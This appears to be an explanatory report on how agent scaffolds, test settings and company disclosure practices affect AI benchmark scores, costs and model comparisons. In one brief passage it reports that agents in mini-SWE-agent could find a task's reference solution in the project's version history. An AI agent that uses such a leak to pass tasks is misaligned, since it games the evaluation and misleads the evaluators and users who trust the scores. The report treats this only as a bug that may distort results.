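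That ratio depends on which models were tested. The eight included small, cheap models such as GPT-5-nano alongside Claude Opus 4.6, and comparing only leading models would probably give a smaller ratio. The calculation also assigns each scaffold a single effect across all models, so it can't show whether a scaffold helps one model and hurts another.

Typical scaffold effects are small in several newer benchmarks. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), the average effects of scaffolds ranged from −0.7 to +0.6 points, while the models' averages spanned 27 points. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether an agent solved a task, the model 2.7%, and the task itself 32%. Inkling, one of the three models in that benchmark, was again an exception, scoring 6 to 8 points lower in PI than in the other two scaffolds.

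### Larger effects on cost

Changing the scaffold often affects token use far more than success rates. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points, while the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

Liu and Han found that the size of the effect depends on the model. On the hard tasks, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, but 3 to 4 times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. Part of the reason is the text that a scaffold sends to the model at every step. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions take up 16,600 tokens, while mini-SWE-agent's take up only 800. But mini-SWE-agent still used the most tokens with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because the model took 141 steps in it, compared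 with 104 in Claude Code, and each step resends the history so far.

Scaffolds that cost more to run often did not produce better results. In Li and colleagues' runs on Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it scored 8 points lower. In Yao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol cost three times as much in Nanobot as in OpenClaw and completed fewer tasks in full.

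These costs are easy to miscount. Arjmandi first reported that deepagents was far more expensive than the vendors' scaffolds, then found that his software had counted deepagents' cached tokens twice. After correcting the error, he estimated that deepagents cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task with Opus 4.8 and 1.2 times as much with GPT-5.5. The Opus figure is uncertain because 58 runs left no record of their usage, and the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3. On HAL's leaderboard, Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench run cost $87 in Claude Code and $169 in CORE-Agent, but double counting was also found in HAL's costs and could explain almost all of that gap.

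### Why the results disagree

Noise explains some of the disagreement. Liu and Han tested for it by running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice with each of three scaffolds on the larger task set. In the first run, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant gap that would have looked like a scaffold effect on its own. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant. Li and colleagues and Yao and colleagues scored each configuration on a single run. Noise would also create a gap between the best and worst of seven scaffolds even if all seven were equally good. But noise of this size can't produce gaps of 30 points or more.

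A poor connection between scaffold and benchmark can also produce a large difference in scores. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. This 54-point difference is larger than any gap between scaffolds described above, and it came from the adapter alone. In a milder case, METR found that its scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and it rescored those runs. HAL's airline results had a similar fault. A large gap between scaffolds is therefore a reason to read the logs before drawing conclusions about either scaffold.

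Some gaps come from a mismatch between a scaffold's tools and the way a model calls them. Yao and colleagues traced part of Qwen's collapse in Goose to calls for a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have. Other models used the shell to read the files. Li and colleagues found that PI sets no default time limit on shell commands, and 34 PI runs hung on their final command. GPT usually set its own limits, which may be why it did so well in PI. OpenHands stops an agent that keeps repeating a failed action. This ended 48 runs in which Kimi K3 kept sending an edit command without the text to insert.

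This evidence comes mostly from logs, which show what went wrong but not how the score would change if it were fixed. Liu and Han did test a fix for Qwen3.8-27B's deficit in OpenCode, which doesn't ask the model to continue when a reply hits the length limit. They raised the limit, and on the tasks where replies had hit it, successful attempts rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. The improvement fits the explanation but is not statistically significant (p = 0.076).

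Another possibility is that large effects appear when researchers compare a weak scaffold with a mature one. This would reconcile the CORE-Bench result with METR's, because the first compared Claude Code with CORE-Agent and the second compared it with ReAct. Nobody has tested this by running ReAct on CORE-Bench with Opus 4.5. A basic scaffold isn't necessarily weak, though. Mini-SWE-agent, which is basic, matched Claude Code in Liu and Han's experiments. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, tested three other scaffolds against mini-SWE-agent, and none improved any model's score. In five of the twelve comparisons, the alternative scored clearly lower, by as much as 29 points. When Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools in one test and its shell in another, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual score on the hard set.

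Training can tie a model to a scaffold. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues, who found that models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another, while the original models varied much less. Whether this explains Opus 4.5's jump is unknown, because outsiders can't compare versions of the model trained with and without Claude Code. Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code on METR's tasks, which suggests that any such training didn't give it a general advantage there.

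Other models also don't consistently score highest with their vendors' scaffolds. Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude on two of Li and colleagues' three benchmarks, and Codex was not the best for GPT on any of them. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared scaffolds associated with five model families against Inspect, a general evaluation framework, on 570 cases. DeepSeek's model scored 4.4 points higher with its associated scaffold than with Inspect, and GLM's scored 6.8 points lower. The results for Claude, GPT and Qwen were compatible with no difference.

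The type of task also matters. For four of the five models Li and colleagues tested, the best scaffold changed from one benchmark to another. METR suggests that Claude Code and Codex may lose some of their value on its tasks because people normally use them interactively. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering more help, even though no user was present. METR didn't test how much this affected the scores.

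Opposite effects on different tasks can also cancel out in an average. Arjmandi's difference of −1.25 points for Opus 4.8 combines two kinds of task. Anthropic's scaffold was 9.0 points behind on 61 tasks from real code repositories and 23.7 points ahead on 19 programming-contest problems. A test of whether the effect differed between the two kinds gave p = 0.003. But Arjmandi chose this division after seeing the results, and 19 problems is a small sample, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the pattern. GPT-5.5 showed no such split, as it solved every contest problem in both scaffolds.

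## Whether scores reported by AI companies can be compared

AI companies usually announce a new model with a table of benchmark scores, and the table often includes rival models. The argument against reading such a table as a ranking goes like this:

1. An agent's score belongs to the model and the scaffold together.
2. Companies use different scaffolds, or don't name the ones they use.
3. A change of scaffold can move a score by more than the gap between leading models.
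4. Two published scores therefore don't show by themselves which model is better.

In the December 2025 post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, HAL co-author Kapoor wrote that most results from AI companies come without information about the scaffold, and he asked the companies to disclose it. He cited Opus 4.5's score, which had nearly doubled with a change of scaffold. He did not say that published scores are useless for comparing models.

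Zhang and colleagues went further in May 2026, arguing that scores on long agent tasks aren't valid for comparing models unless the scaffold is public. Even then, they want either one scaffold for every model or an experiment that varies scaffolds and models together. They also claim that, among leading models of similar ability, the scaffold often affects scores at least as much as the model does.

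### Gaps between models and gaps between scaffolds

Zhang and colleagues' main example is SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long programming tasks from the company Scale AI. Six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one scaffold, while Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in that scaffold. The 4.9-point range matches the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page, where the six models score between 41.0% and 45.9%. Each score has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so the highest and lowest scores are less than two standard errors apart.

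The 9.5-point gain has weaker support. Opus 4.5's score of 55.4% in Claude Code appears in a chart by Quesma (2026), which marks it as self-reported. AI Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists 52% for the same model, averaged over five attempts. With that figure, the gain is about 6 points.

How Opus 4.5 compares with GPT-5.2-Codex depends on whose scores are used. OpenAI reported 56.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.2-Codex advances software engineering with better reasoning and context understanding* (2025), while Scale measured 41.0%.

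| Scores used, in percent | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale's for both | 45.9 | 41.0 | Opus by 4.9 |
| AI Stats' for Opus, OpenAI's for GPT | 52.0 | 56.4 | GPT by 4.4 |
| Claude Code's for Opus, OpenAI's for GPT | 55.4 | 56.4 | GPT by 1.0 |
| Scale's for Opus, OpenAI's for GPT | 45.9 | 56.4 | GPT by 10.5 |

The scaffold may not fully explain why OpenAI's reported score is 15 points higher than the score Scale measured. The reasoning effort and the limits on each attempt could also have differed.

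The gap between models is also larger among newer entries. Scale ran five of them in mini-SWE-agent, and their scores range from 46.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 61.5% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. A 9.5-point gain could change the order of adjacent models but wouldn't move the last model to first place.

Those five scores may be affected by a bug. Morph (2026) cites a report that agents in mini-SWE-agent could find the reference solution in a project's version history, and Scale hasn't said whether its runs used a corrected version. Zhang and colleagues' SWE-bench Pro figures also came from Morph, including one in which a search tool called WarpGrep reversed the order of two models. Morph makes WarpGrep, and the tool's gain of about 2 points is smaller than the margin of error on Scale's leaderboard.

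Zhang and colleagues' largest example of a gain from a company scaffold compares scores from two different models. They list xAI's Grok 4 as gaining 14 to 16 points on SWE-bench Verified, from 58.6% in SWE-Agent to between 72% and 75% in xAI's own scaffold. The lower score appears on Vals AI's *Grok 4* page, but the higher one is for Grok 4 Code. It came from a leak before Grok 4's launch, and TestingCatalog's *Grok 4 benchmarks leak with 45% score on Humanity Last Exam* said the leaked numbers might be placeholders. PrimeTel's *xAI launches Grok 4 AI model* also attributes the 72–75% to Grok 4 Code, which xAI had not yet released. xAI also launched Grok 4 without a model card, as Willison (2025) pointed out.

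Even if Grok 4's gain is real, it cannot be compared with the 4.9-point spread, because the two figures come from different benchmarks. A report by the research group Epoch AI gives Zhang and colleagues better evidence for SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI found score differences between scaffolds of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking.

They also tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice in each of three scaffolds. The simplest scaffold had no retries or context shortening. The fullest had both, plus self-checks and a way to return to an earlier state. Moving from the simplest to the fullest raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while the best and worst models in any one scaffold differed by 2.5 to 5 points. The average variance across scaffolds was 18.48, compared with 2.37 across models, a ratio of 7.8.

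The design favors a high ratio, because Zhang and colleagues chose the three models for their similar scores on a coding leaderboard and built the scaffolds to differ. They don't claim that the ratio applies elsewhere, and they acknowledge that leaderboard scores are a poor test of whether models are comparable, since those scores depend on scaffolds too. They also count six reversals, out of a possible nine, in the order of two models. Each score is based on 200 rollouts, so the standard error of the difference between two models is about 5 points if the rollouts are independent. No gap between models was larger than that, so all six reversals could be due to chance.

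The third step of the argument is therefore true of some closely matched models, but not in general. In tests by METR and by Liu and Han, the scaffold had little effect on most models' success rates. A 20-point lead is also much harder to attribute to the scaffold than a 3-point lead.

### What the companies state

Anthropic and OpenAI both report scores on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a benchmark of scientific research tasks for agents. The table compares what Anthropic says about the benchmark on its *Claude Fable 5.2* page (November 2026) with what OpenAI says in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement (September 2026).

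| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the company's new model | 74.6% | 64.6% |
| Score given for GPT-6 Astra | 68.1% | 64.6% |
| Scaffold | Not named; methods are in the system card | Not named |
| Reasoning effort | Highest available | Whichever level scored highest |
| Attempts per task | Not stated | Not stated |
| Subset of tasks | Not stated | Not stated |

The two companies' scores for the same model differ by 3.5 points, and neither company explains the difference on its page. Fable 5.2 leads Astra by 6.5 or 10 points, depending on which company's score is used. Both companies report 52.6% for the older Claude Fable 5.1.

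Their rules for reasoning effort also differ. Anthropic reports a model's score at the highest setting, while OpenAI reports the best score from any setting. More effort doesn't always help. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 by changing the model's reported best setting on one benchmark from "max" to "high". Taking the best of several noisy scores also tends to inflate the result a little.

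System cards, the technical reports that accompany new models, give more detail than the release pages. According to Digital Applied (2026), the coding scores in Anthropic's Fable 5 card are averages over five trials at maximum effort and default sampling settings, unless noted otherwise. Anthropic copied rivals' scores from the rivals' cards and didn't rerun the tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* also takes most rivals' scores from the companies that make the models. It uses one attempt per task and averages repeated trials on smaller benchmarks. A single table can therefore combine scores that different companies obtained under different test conditions.

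Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026) also specifies a scaffold, by linking to the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard filtered for Terminus-2. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the model card for a later model, refers readers to a separate page for the methods. Some of the information Kapoor asked for is therefore public, but readers have to collect it from release pages, footnotes, system cards and methodology documents.

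Details in the footnotes can greatly affect whether scores are comparable. Anthropic notes that each company's scores on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, come from different tasks. OpenAI notes that the Claude scores it used for OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use benchmark, come from the official settings rather than the modified tasks and grading in one of Anthropic's system cards. On FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions resembling those in Codex.

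Another footnote is about ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model learns to solve unfamiliar environments. Astra scored 99.9%, compared with 7.8% for its predecessor, a jump that The Next Web (2026) called striking. OpenAI ran Astra in its own scaffold with two changed settings. OpenAI says these settings better match real-world use and don't target the benchmark. The footnote describes only Astra's run, so readers can't tell how much of the jump came from the settings.

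### What benchmark papers disclose

Researchers who introduce benchmarks also leave out details. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* with two reports that gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model. The scores came from runs with different scaffolds, and after an afternoon of reading, the two researchers still couldn't tell which score to cite.

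They then checked twelve benchmark papers for five kinds of information: the exact benchmark and grader, the scaffold and its environment, the model settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. They scored each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 on each kind. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older benchmarks without agents averaged 0.66. None of the eight reported the cost of running the models, and none fully specified the scaffold and environment.

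The agent papers average 0.36 without the scaffold category, so the scores don't support Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's suggestion that this category, which doesn't apply to the older benchmarks, lowered the average. More serious caveats are that one person did all the scoring in one pass and that the paper describes several scores as close calls. The audit also covers papers that introduce benchmarks, not the reports in which companies announce models, so it can't show how much companies disclose.

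### What a company's own scaffold can show

A company has legitimate reasons to test a model in its own scaffold. Many customers will use the model in that scaffold, and testing it in a common one can understate what it can do, as may have happened with Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent. Kapoor expects this problem to grow. Companies can train models to work well with their own scaffolds. This gives them an advantage over independent developers, who have to keep adapting their scaffolds to new models.

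A model may perform differently for customers than it did in the company's evaluations. OpenAI ran its evaluations in a research environment or through its API, and notes that the production version of ChatGPT may give slightly different output because its prompts and tools differ.

If each company reports its model's best performance, scores from different scaffolds might still be comparable. Morph takes roughly this view of SWE-bench Pro, treating companies' scores as comparable with each other but not with Scale's. But companies may put different amounts of work and computing power into their tests, and outsiders can't check whether a published score is the best a model can do.

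Scores based on different numbers of attempts can still be comparable. On AI Stats, Gemini 3.1 Pro's SWE-bench Pro score comes from a single attempt, and Opus 4.5's is an average over five. Both estimate the same kind of success rate, but the average is more precise. Counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded would be a different measure.

Whether scores are comparable depends on what a reader wants to know. Testers should give every model the same scaffold, tasks, limits and grader to find out how models perform in a fixed setting. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a test like this, in which every model used the Terminus-2 scaffold. The results may not hold in other scaffolds.

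Measuring each model's best performance takes more work. Testers need to try several scaffolds with each model, including the vendor's, and put similar effort into tuning each combination. They should choose the best scaffold on one set of tasks and measure its score on another, because otherwise the score will partly reflect luck. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page partly does this by reporting results from Claude Code and Codex as well as from a simple common scaffold.

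Zhang and colleagues recommend testing at least two models in each of two scaffolds. If model A leads model B by 10 points in one scaffold and by 2 in the other, the 8-point difference measures how much the comparison depends on the scaffold, which can't be measured by testing both models in only one scaffold.

### Differences that remain with a shared scaffold

Models tested with the same scaffold can still run under different conditions. For HAL, Kapoor and colleagues ran some models at "high" reasoning effort, which meant a budget of 4,096 tokens for Anthropic's models. OpenAI doesn't publish the budgets behind its settings, so "high" may mean quite different amounts of reasoning for Claude and o4-mini.

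The model itself can change too. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without notice but keep its name. They also warn that services such as OpenRouter, which pass requests to various hosts, may serve a model at different numerical precisions under one name. Lower precision makes a model cheaper to run but can change its answers.

Safety systems can bring a second model into a run. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when a safety filter flags a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic either refuses it or has the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answer. The switch is automatic in Claude Code, but developers who use the API have to set it up. Digital Applied reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's Terminal-Bench trials in the system card switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the model scored 85.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with a second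 model's help, and 79.0% when Vals AI counted the assisted tasks as failures.

Scores can also depend on limits on time, hardware and turns. The developers of Terminal-Bench adjusted the time, processor and memory limits in version 4.0 because tight limits had caused failures unrelated to the agents' ability. Scale Labs limited some agents on its SWE-bench Pro leaderboard to 50 turns and allowed others 250.

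### Better ways to report scores

The simplest remedy is to name the scaffold beside the model. *The Open Agent Leaderboard* does this for six benchmarks, and also gives the scaffold's version and the average cost per task. Claude Opus 4.5 has four of the top five places:

| Scaffold | Success with Opus 4.5 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Solo | 73% | $8.54 |
| Claude Code | 67% | $8.03 |
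| Smolagent | 66% | $4.39 |
| ReAct with tool shortlisting | 62% | $3.78 |

The highest score comes from a scaffold built with OpenAI's software, not Anthropic's. The leaderboard's developers still conclude that the model explains most of the differences in their results. Epoch AI also reports Terminal-Bench results for combinations of model and scaffold.

A scaffold's name leaves out much of what can affect a score, so Zhang and colleagues propose a standard "Harness Card" listing the tools, step limits, retry rules, context handling and other settings used for each result. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose that the software automatically produce a similar record after each run, including the date, the number of attempts and an identifier for the exact software environment. To show how this could work, they wrote additions of about 30 lines for two open-source tools, SWE-Agent and BrowserGym.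 A leaderboard could require such records without waiting for AI companies to agree on a standard.

Disclosure would show readers that two scores came from different conditions, but not how much those conditions affected the scores. It also would not stop a company from choosing the scaffold that most favors its model, a risk that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Arena, which ranks AI models, instead assigns models and other components to agents at random and estimates how much each component improves performance. Its first ranking using this method covers only the main model in each agent, and rankings of scaffold components are to follow.
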